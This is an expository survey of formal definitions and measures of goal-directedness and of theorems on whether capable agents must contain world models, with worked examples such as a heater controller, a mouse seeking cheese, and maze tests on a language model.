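A claim that a system maximises utility can be wrong only if it restricts which utility functions count. It has to specify their domain (for example, temperatures and costs rather than whole histories), the class of functions allowed on that domain, and the range of situations in which the system is supposed to maximise the same function.

For the one-step heater controller, such a claim might be that it maximises expected utility, counting 1 for warmth minus the price of any heating, at every price between 0 and 1. After a first reading of "cold", heating is worth 0.9 minus the price and waiting is worth 0.14. After "warm", heating is worth the same but waiting is worth 0.56. The controller should always heat when the price is below 0.34, heat only after "cold" when it is between 0.34 and 0.76, and never heat when it is higher. A switch wired to the sensor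 heats only after "cold" whatever the price, so it matches the controller at the original price of 0.4 but fails the test at 0.2 and 0.9.

However, the switch fails to maximise this utility function only if the claim also fixes the beliefs. Suppose somebody believes that the sensor is perfect, that the heater never fails, and that without heating a warm room stays warm and a cold room stays cold. Given those beliefs, heating after "cold" and waiting after "warm" is the best policy at every price between 0 and 1, so the switch maximises the same utility function.

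## How can goal-directedness be defined and measured?

A test can disprove a precise claim that a system maximises utility, but passing the test does not show how much attributing a goal to the system helps an observer understand it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard for judging this, and many later definitions of goal-directedness build on it.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system's behavior. In the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. In the design stance, the observer assumes that each part does the job for which a designer, or evolution, produced it. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. Dennett considers the intentional stance justified when it makes predictions more accurate or easier.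 In his view, any system for which it works well enough has beliefs and goals, whatever goes on inside it.

This standard answers the objection that every behaviour maximises some utility function, because it requires a goal to predict behaviour better than a mechanical description does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" describes it briefly and usefully. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

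Researchers who write about goal-directedness, many of them in AI safety, tend to expect five things of a definition.

| Expectation | What it requires | How the intentional stance fares |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Some utility functions do not count as goals | It leaves "goal" undefined |
| Explanation | A goal predicts the system better than a mechanical account does, and more so as goal-directedness rises | This is its central idea |
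| Generalisation | The system adapts when its surroundings change | Well, if the system can sense the change |
| Far-sightedness | The system considers long-term consequences | It has no such requirement |
| Efficiency | The system needs only a little ability, but pursues its goal more efficiently as goal-directedness rises | Well, because it assumes rationality |

Far-sightedness as a criterion for goal-directedness comes almost entirely from AI safety, where the main worries concern systems that plan for distant outcomes. Psychologists put more weight on generalisation. They contrast goal-directed behaviour with habits, which are automatic and take little effort but adapt poorly when circumstances change. Some researchers would look for a definition under which the arguments about AI risk hold, rather than start from intuitions, and would give up the arguments if there isn't one.

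The main weakness of the intentional stance is that Dennett does not specify how to measure "better" prediction. People also adopt the stance easily. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning users' sentences into questions.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues replace the informal judgement with Bayes's rule. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and considers two families of explanation. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what came before. An agent description consists of a utility function, and the observer expects the best action for that function, apart from occasional errors. Let $M_d(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the devices under consideration, and $M_g(y \mid x)$ the probability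 averaged over all the goals. With even prior odds,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device reacts only to what is in the cell ahead (six possibilities) and to its own last move (four), so there are 24 situations and over $10^{14}$ deterministic devices.

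Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight towards the red balloon, each the single best move available. If every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance, this run has probability 1/11 under the red goal. The run is very unlikely under the other three goals, so averaging over all four gives about 1/44, or 0.023. A device would have reacted in the same way to the same situation ten times, which has probability $3!\,10!/13! \approx 0.0035$ averaged over all devices. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

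If the triangle instead follows the walls for two laps of 20 steps, it repeats the same eight reactions, four along the walls and four at the corners. The device average is about $10^{-13}$. About half the moves lead away from any given balloon, so the figure for the goals is much lower, at about $10^{-25}$. These figures agree with Orseau and colleagues' finding that their method classifies circling as device-like and heading straight for one place as agent-like. They also let an agent change its goal occasionally, so a triangle that sets off for one balloon and then turns towards another can still count as an agent.

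The result depends on the choice of devices and their prior probabilities. If the devices include every computer program, with shorter programs favoured, some contain a complete planner and a utility function. Such a device imitates an agent perfectly, so the agent description can never have more than a fixed advantage, which depends on the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that run slowly. But their agent descriptions are not penalised for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function.

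Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, also uses program length, but defines a degree of goal-directedness. A policy has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least $g$ if, for some beliefs and utility function, every policy that does at least as well takes at least $g$ more bits to describe than the beliefs and utility function together. The twitching robot scores low because "always twitch" is as short as the goal of twitching. A strong chess program could score high because the rules of chess are short and good play takes a long program. It would not score high if a short program could play as well by searching through possible moves.

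### Would the system act differently in a different world?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to the comparison of agents with devices in *Discovering Agents*. First, simple problems leave nothing to compress. The heater, for example, has only four deterministic policies, so naming one takes two bits whether or not the description refers to a goal. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the method may classify it as an agent.

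"Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would qualify, since it would set different prices if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

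In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. They also swap if the cheese keeps its original odds but the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese unseen in a single trial, the result doesn't show whether the mouse would adapt, because it has no chance to learn of the change.

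Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure. They represent the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the cheese's usual location as separate variables in a causal graph, and test which of them respond to changes in the others. From the results, their algorithms, which they prove correct under stated assumptions, identify which variables are decisions and which are the utilities those decisions serve.

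The definition classifies some familiar machines in unexpected ways. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy produced by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once training has stopped, although the training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple systems often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them. However, it means that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of its history the observer includes.

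MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the result depends on the observer in another way. A causal model of the same system can include or omit separate variables for the mouse's rule and the state of the ice, and the algorithm finds an agent only when the model includes them. The definition also gives a yes-or-no answer, although Dennett's standard is a matter of degree.

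### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a stated utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. The observer must not assume perfect competence, since a clumsy agent may still have a goal. So for every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it. If $\Pi_u$ is the set of these policies, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy $\pi$ is

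$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi \in \Pi_u} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \bigl(\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. For a single decision, each policy in $\Pi_u$ chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the action's expected utility. The number $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta = 0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the best action.

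Consider one choice between a better and a worse action. If a system picks the better one with probability $q$, the most accurate prediction also gives that action probability $q$, and the score in bits is

$$1 + q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

A system that always picks the better action scores 1 bit. One that does so 75% of the time scores $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. Their mouse, which goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, also scores 0.19, but that is 0.28 bits.)

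In the heated room, the controller gets one of two equally likely readings and then chooses an action. When only the next step counts, the four policies score as follows.

| Policy | Expected utility | MEG in bits | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only after "cold" | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Always heat | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Never heat | 0.35 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Heat only after "warm" | 0.32 | 1 | −1 |

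The worst policy scores as highly as the best because doing as badly as possible is also unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative sign to policies that do worse than random would remove this oddity, and the last column does this. Always heating loses only 0.03 of expected utility but scores lower than that might suggest, because a single value of $\beta$ has to fit the policy's behaviour after both readings. The best fit predicts heating with probability 0.90 after "cold" and only 0.41 after "warm", so it is often wrong about a controller that always heats. MEG measures the evidence that a system is optimising, which can be weak even when the system does well.

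MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and that the score is zero if the system's decisions cannot affect utility. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer problem provides more evidence. If the utility function is unknown, the observer can take the highest score over a class of functions. The class must not include utilities over the system's own actions, since every deterministic policy would then get the maximum score.

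They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must cross from one corner to another beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. In a second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but they enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score relative to the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies succeed at an easier task. The best score over a class of utility functions, represented by a neural network, stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had.

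Another theorem covers decisions that affect a target only through an intermediate variable. If the observer considers every utility function over each variable, the decisions score at least as highly for the intermediate variable as for the target. A system directed at next week's outcome will therefore seem at least as directed at tomorrow's, so an observer can find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a week. But the measure can't show whether the system has any goal for next week, so it does not meet the expectation of far-sightedness.

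MEG also depends on the situations in which the observer sees the system. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a single differing action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, which might distinguish a system's goal from something that has merely coincided with it so far.

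### Attributing beliefs to a physical state

A utility function predicts behaviour only when combined with beliefs, and the measures above either take the environment as known or let the observer supply a model of it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when an observer can attribute both beliefs and a goal to a machine's internal states. Each input updates the machine's internal state $m$, and its output $\omega(m)$ depends only on that state. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map $\psi$ that assigns to each internal state a belief about the POMDP's hidden state. When an input moves the machine from $m$ to $m'$, $\psi(m')$ must be the result of updating $\psi(m)$ by Bayes's rule on the action and the input. The machine's output must also be the action that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the POMDP chooses given its belief, so that $\omega(m) =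 \pi^*(\psi(m))$.

The counter in the tiger problem meets both conditions, although it contains no probabilities. Let $k$ be the number of times the agent has heard the tiger on the left minus the number of times on the right. Each sound multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15 in favour of one side. The map is then

$$\psi(\text{tiger on the left} \mid k) = \frac{1}{1 + (0.15/0.85)^k},$$

which gives 0.5 at $k=0$, 0.85 at $k=1$ and 0.97 at $k=2$. Each new sound changes the counter by 1, which has the same effect as applying Bayes's rule, and the counter returns to 0 when the problem restarts. The second condition holds because the counter already follows the best policy.

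This interpretation is not unique. The same counter's states could also be interpreted as beliefs of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 about a tiger whose sounds are right 90% of the time. The interpretation also does not depend on where the counter is, so in a building without tigers it would still be a consistent reasoner with a false model of the world. Biehl and Virgo accept this because they require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. However, they require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes systems that only approximate it.

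The conditions are easy to meet. The switch in the heated room meets them if it is interpreted as believing that its sensor and heater are perfect, the same belief that made it optimal at every price. Its two states then represent certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm. The real sensor may read "cold" just after the switch has heated the room. That reading is impossible under this interpretation, and the conditions don't constrain what a machine does after an impossible input. A rock also meets the conditions if the observer models it as a machine with only one possible output.

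McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal states and consider only its complete behaviour, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. Each of their interpretations combines an environment with an event called success. The goal attributed to the system is to maximise the probability that success happens at least once, though the system may never find out whether it has succeeded.

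This kind of goal changes how the attributed beliefs should update. Suppose an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the agent enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the agent enters environment Y, where action B always succeeds. The agent cannot tell X from Y. Ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, so an agent that only wanted to succeed from now on would choose A. But under this goal a second success adds nothing, so choosing A leaves the total probability of success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. The agent should therefore act as if it were certainly in Y.

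McGregor and colleagues call the matching update rule value-laden filtering. Like ordinary filtering, it conditions on the agent's actions and observations, but it also conditions on success not having happened yet, even if it has. They prove that if a policy is optimal for one combination of environment and goal, then after every step the rest of the policy is optimal for the combination updated by this rule. An observer can also keep the ordinary form of Bayes's rule by attributing to the agent a slightly different environment, in which success can happen only once. Both accounts fit the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone what the agent believes or how its beliefs change.

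The theorem can fail for agents with limited memory. Suppose a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always leaving and never leaving both fail. The best strategy is to leave with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. At the second exit, the updated problem would require the driver to leave for certain, but the driver still leaves with probability one half. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this well-known problem to show that some optimal behaviour does not fit any belief that updates by value-laden filtering.

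They prove that, without such limits, every system has at least one interpretation, and that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic. The proof relies on an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible, much like Shah's construction. Their technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether the method of Orseau and colleagues can in principle separate agents from other systems. This doubt is too strong if the aim is to find the better predictor, because an interpretation can exist and still predict badly or take too long to describe. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank interpretations, although ranking them was the main point of Dennett's proposal.

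### Tests on language models

Goal-directedness is hard to measure in language models because a model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate the two. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), the method estimates a model's relevant abilities in controlled settings, works out the best that a system with those abilities could do, and compares this with what the model does. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two subtasks 80% of the time. If a job requires both and the errors are independent, the model should complete about 64% of such jobs. Completing only 30% would suggest that it was not making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from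 performance and carries over from one task to another.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They showed GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, whole mazes as text and asked it to move step by step to a goal square. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares on a side, with six wall densities ranging from fully open to a maze without loops. There were ten mazes of each type, and the model had ten runs in each maze. The share of optimal moves fell as mazes grew larger or denser. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference.

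The model also handled intermediate goals, reaching the end goal in every run when it needed a key to open a door. But when the experimenters removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

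To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The best probe identified up to about 76% of squares correctly. It located the model's position and the goal to within two squares on average, but identified walls poorly. The researchers then computed the best moves on the maps decoded by the probes and compared them with the model's actual moves.

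| Mazes | Moves optimal in the true maze | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of 7 squares | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| Side of 15 squares | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Most walls (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, about 58% of the mistakes were good moves on the decoded map, which suggests the model often pursued the right goal using an inaccurate map of the maze. The evidence for this is moderate. In an open maze, two of the four moves usually lead closer to any given square, so some mistakes would count as good moves even on an unrelated map. The true maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map in nearly every condition. Considering several likely positions for the model and the goal instead of one improved the fit, but some improvement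 is expected because more candidate positions make more moves count as optimal.

The researchers also used probes to detect plans in the model's internal activity. Immediately after the model had reasoned, a probe could identify its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% by chance. For sequences of five moves or more, the activity before reasoning was more informative, although the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Reasoning may therefore shift what the activity encodes from the general layout towards the next step. It is less clear whether the model uses the information the probes detect. The researchers replaced parts of its activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the starting point had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in all layers at once and at particular points in the text.

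### Are goals detected or attributed?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well the observer's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. They point out that Dennett's own account allows several goals to explain the same behaviour equally well, so a researcher who relies on it has no basis for claiming to have detected the system's real goal.

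Some of their examples concern MEG directly. In a grid without cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse acts optimally, and MEG gives it a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so every behaviour counts as equally directed towards cheese. But MEG measures evidence, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way, so 0 seems right.

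Their objection about precision is harder to answer. An observer can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and behaviour that fits one description often fits many others. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later.

Measuring goal-directedness relative to a stated utility function partly answers this. Suppose the cheese is always on the only yellow plate, and the mouse always goes there. "Cheese" and "yellow" then both score 1 bit per trial. If an experimenter puts the plate on the opposite side from the cheese in half of the trials, and the mouse still always goes to the cheese, "cheese" still scores 1 bit but "yellow" falls to 0, because the mouse reaches the plate only half the time. Two observers who agree on the utility function, the available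 actions and the situations must get the same score, so an attribution can be wrong even though it depends on those choices.

Other agents make the calculation harder. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and a move away from the cheese might be a bluff or a mistake. Rajcic and Søgaard note that models of such reasoning quickly become too large to compute. They recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead, without first defining the systems' goals. This could reveal dangerous behaviour nobody had thought to look for. But an observer still needs some account of a system's goals to predict what it will do outside the simulation.

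They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers identified a network's task from its weights no better than chance. This is an obstacle to a general detector of goals, but the internal states of a particular system may still be informative. Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on the activity of one model, where a given pattern is more likely to keep the same meaning.

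No measure supplies the list of goals to test, so the observer has to come up with them. In the mazes with useless keys, a score for reaching the goal square counts each detour to a key as an error. An observer who thought of keys as a possible goal could instead score the agent on collecting them, which would count the same detours as evidence of a second goal.

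## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

An observer who sets an agent's goals can use its behaviour to find out what it knows about its world. Researchers have long disputed whether an agent needs to know much. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from direct reactions to it without any internal representation. Two decades earlier, a theorem from cybernetics had seemed to rule this out.

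### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They noted that engineers, by contrast, regarded modelling a system as just one way to design a regulator for it.

In their setting, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator sees $S$ and chooses $R$ by a rule, which may be random. It succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the entropy of $Z$. Entropy is 0 when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the probabilities of the outcomes become more even.

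Suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B from the same state. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. A fully successful regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random adds unnecessary complexity, so the simplest regulators take exactly one action in each state. $R$ is then a function of $S$, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

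This conclusion is much weaker than the claim in their title. A function of the state can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state may count as a model. The regulator also sees the state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. Finally, an outcome with low entropy is predictable but not necessarily good. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance. By its standard, the best regulator for a heated room that starts cold never turns on the heat, because the room then stays cold for certain (an entropy of 0), whereas heating warms it only 90% of the time (an entropy of 0.47 bits). The original paper nevertheless has over 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.

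Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, considers the title of the original theorem's paper false if "model" has its usual meaning, and offers a repair. Wentworth's regulator maximises expected utility and sees only some evidence $X$ about the state $S$, such as a sensor reading. If two readings lead to the same probabilities for the state, the same actions are best after both, and a regulator without unnecessary variation will respond to both in the same way. Its action then depends only on its belief state, $P(S \mid X)$. This result shows only that the regulator behaves like one that calculates these probabilities, and it may arrive at the same actions in some other way.

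To draw a conclusion about the regulator's internals, Wentworth adds a memory, $M$. The regulator sees $X$, stores something about it in $M$, and only later receives another input, $Y$, which determines the problem it has to solve. Suppose that any two different beliefs about the state require different actions for at least one value of $Y$. Then an optimal regulator's memory must distinguish between all different beliefs. If the memory also holds no more information than the regulator needs, it distinguishes nothing else, so its contents correspond one-to-one to beliefs.

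The heater controller would be in this position if it learned the price of heating only after its readings were no longer available. At a fixed price of 0.4, it could store a single bit, "heat" or "wait". One bit is not enough if the price can be anything between 0 and 1. A controller that believes the room is warm with probability $q$ should heat when the price is below $0.9 - 0.7q$. Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.69 both call for heating at a price of 0.4, but at 0.5 the controller should heat if its belief is 0.2 and wait if it is 0.69. Any two different beliefs have different break-even prices, so a memory that merged them would lead to a mistake at some price.

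This is an improvement, because the need to prepare for many problems forces the regulator to keep a belief. But the theorem assumes that the system has a separate memory through which all the evidence must pass. It also concerns only beliefs about the present state. The numbers 0.9 and 0.7, which describe how the room responds to actions, need not be in $M$, since they could be built into the rule that turns $M$ and the price into an action.

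### Reading a model off the switching points

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment's mechanisms must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how strongly. Their proof uses the points at which a change in the environment makes a different action best for the agent.

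In the heated room, suppose the sensor is perfect and the room is cold. An observer knows the controller's utility function and that waiting leaves a cold room cold, but not the probability $p$ that heating works. The observer disconnects the heater with probability $\lambda$ at each step and tells the controller $\lambda$. Heating is then worth $(1-\lambda)p - 0.4$ and waiting is worth 0. A controller that adapts perfectly will heat when $\lambda$ is small and wait when it is large. If it switches at $\lambda = 5/9$, then $\frac{4}{9}p = 0.4$, so the observer can infer that $p = 0.9$ without watching the heater run.

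Richens and colleagues use the same idea but keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which maps a history and a goal to an action. The goals are the temporal-logic goals described earlier, and a goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence of sub-goals.

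Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. It has maximum goal depth $n$ and failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi').$$

An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ achieves each goal at least half as often as the best possible policy. The definition doesn't require the agent to satisfy axioms of rationality or have a particular design, except that it must not act at random.

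To learn how often heating warms a cold room, an observer can give the agent an either-or goal, which works like a choice between two bets:

- Heat now, then heat a cold room ten times, with at most $k$ successes.
- Wait now, then heat a cold room ten times, with more than $k$ successes.

The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets. Between attempts it has to wait for the room to go cold again, which eventually happens. It cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so its best chance of winning each bet is a binomial probability. If heating works 90% of the time, the chances are as follows.

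| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Choice of a perfect agent | Choice if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | more than 7 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than 8 | more than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 9 | either |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | at most 10 | at most 10 |

A perfect agent switches at $k = 9$, the median number of successes, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.9. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ can choose either bet at $k = 9$, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. It switches at 9 or 10, giving an estimate of 0.9 or 1. More attempts make the estimate more precise but also make the goal deeper. Each attempt involves two sub-goals (heating in a cold room and getting the required result) and the opening action adds one, so ten attempts need a depth of 21.

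Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. If a transition has true probability $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an agent with $n = 101$, which allows 50 attempts, and $\delta = 0.5$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$ when a transition's true probability is 0.5, and at most about 0.02 when it is 0.01. The second bound is smaller, but it is twice the probability itself, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.03. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and know very little about rare events, such as a heater catching fire.

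The bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, for any failure rate below 1. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy ($\delta = 0.9$) at a depth of 501 determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to achieve long-term goals even occasionally.

Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy, and Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal. Their method avoids the ambiguity about goals in inverse reinforcement learning because the observer chooses the goal. It assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment. If the agent is competent only according to its own mistaken model, the method recovers that model instead.

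The either-or goals also require the agent to commit to one option before it has tried anything. An agent that starts out ignorant but learns quickly could fail them, even though it might soon become good at most tasks in that environment. The theorem therefore applies to what an agent must already know to succeed at a new goal on the first attempt. Brooks's robots, which react to the world as they encounter it, don't have to meet that standard.

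### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless for an agent with a maximum depth of 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could extract a useful bound from such an agent's policy. A myopic agent is optimal for every goal that it must achieve at the next step, yet its policy places no limit on any single transition probability.

This is because a myopic agent only has to know which action is best for each set of target states. If it heats when the goal is "warm at the next step", an observer learns that heating is at least as likely as waiting to produce warmth. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.02 and 0.01, or even equal, in which case either choice is optimal. A myopic policy can reveal how actions compare, but not how likely any of them is to work. Richens and colleagues' deeper goals reveal more because the agent has to compare different numbers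 of successes for the same action.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. For the most trained agents, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it to 600 only cut the error to 0.031. Most of the remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in what the agents had learned.

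All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the procedure worked well. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for it to work. However, every agent had an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but it provides no evidence about agents built without one.

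### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments with hidden states. Random choices make an agent's behaviour less informative, because the agent can hedge between the two bets. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so its failure rate is at most 0.5 even though its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half and looks for the threshold at which the agent's more probable choice changes. With a depth of 101 and $\delta = 0.25$, the error for a true probability of 0.5 is at most 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that never acts at random.

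The same bound holds when states are hidden, even if the agent receives the same observation in every state. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make the required attempts, without knowing that it has. It needs knowledge only for its opening bet. This extension is limited because the goals still refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if they referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. The proof might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

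Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 50 attempts, the either-or goal covers $2^{50}$ sequences of success and failure, more than $10^{15}$. The observer can instead offer the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on 21 successful heatings in a row than on a single failure, but prefers the single failure to 22 successes in a row. Then $p^{21} \ge 1-p \ge p^{22}$, so $p$ is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

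These theorems require a minimum level of performance on every test goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's regret is low on average, where regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that always chooses the worse side has a regret of 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 on this bet chooses it only 4% of the time. The agent's choices on close bets are less informative, because mistakes there add little regret.

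The weaker assumption gives a weaker bound. Greater depth eventually removes the whole error in Richens and colleagues' bound, but Nayebi's bound includes a term proportional to the average regret, which depth does not reduce. This makes sense, because an agent can do well on average and still be completely wrong about a few transitions.

Nayebi's main result on hidden states concerns memory. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left three times and then once on the right has about an 83% chance of hearing it on the left next. If the agent has heard only one sound, from the right, the chance is about 26%. An agent that remembers only the latest sound has to bet the same way in both cases. However it bets, even at random, its regret averages at least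 0.33 over the two histories. An agent with lower average regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes between them.

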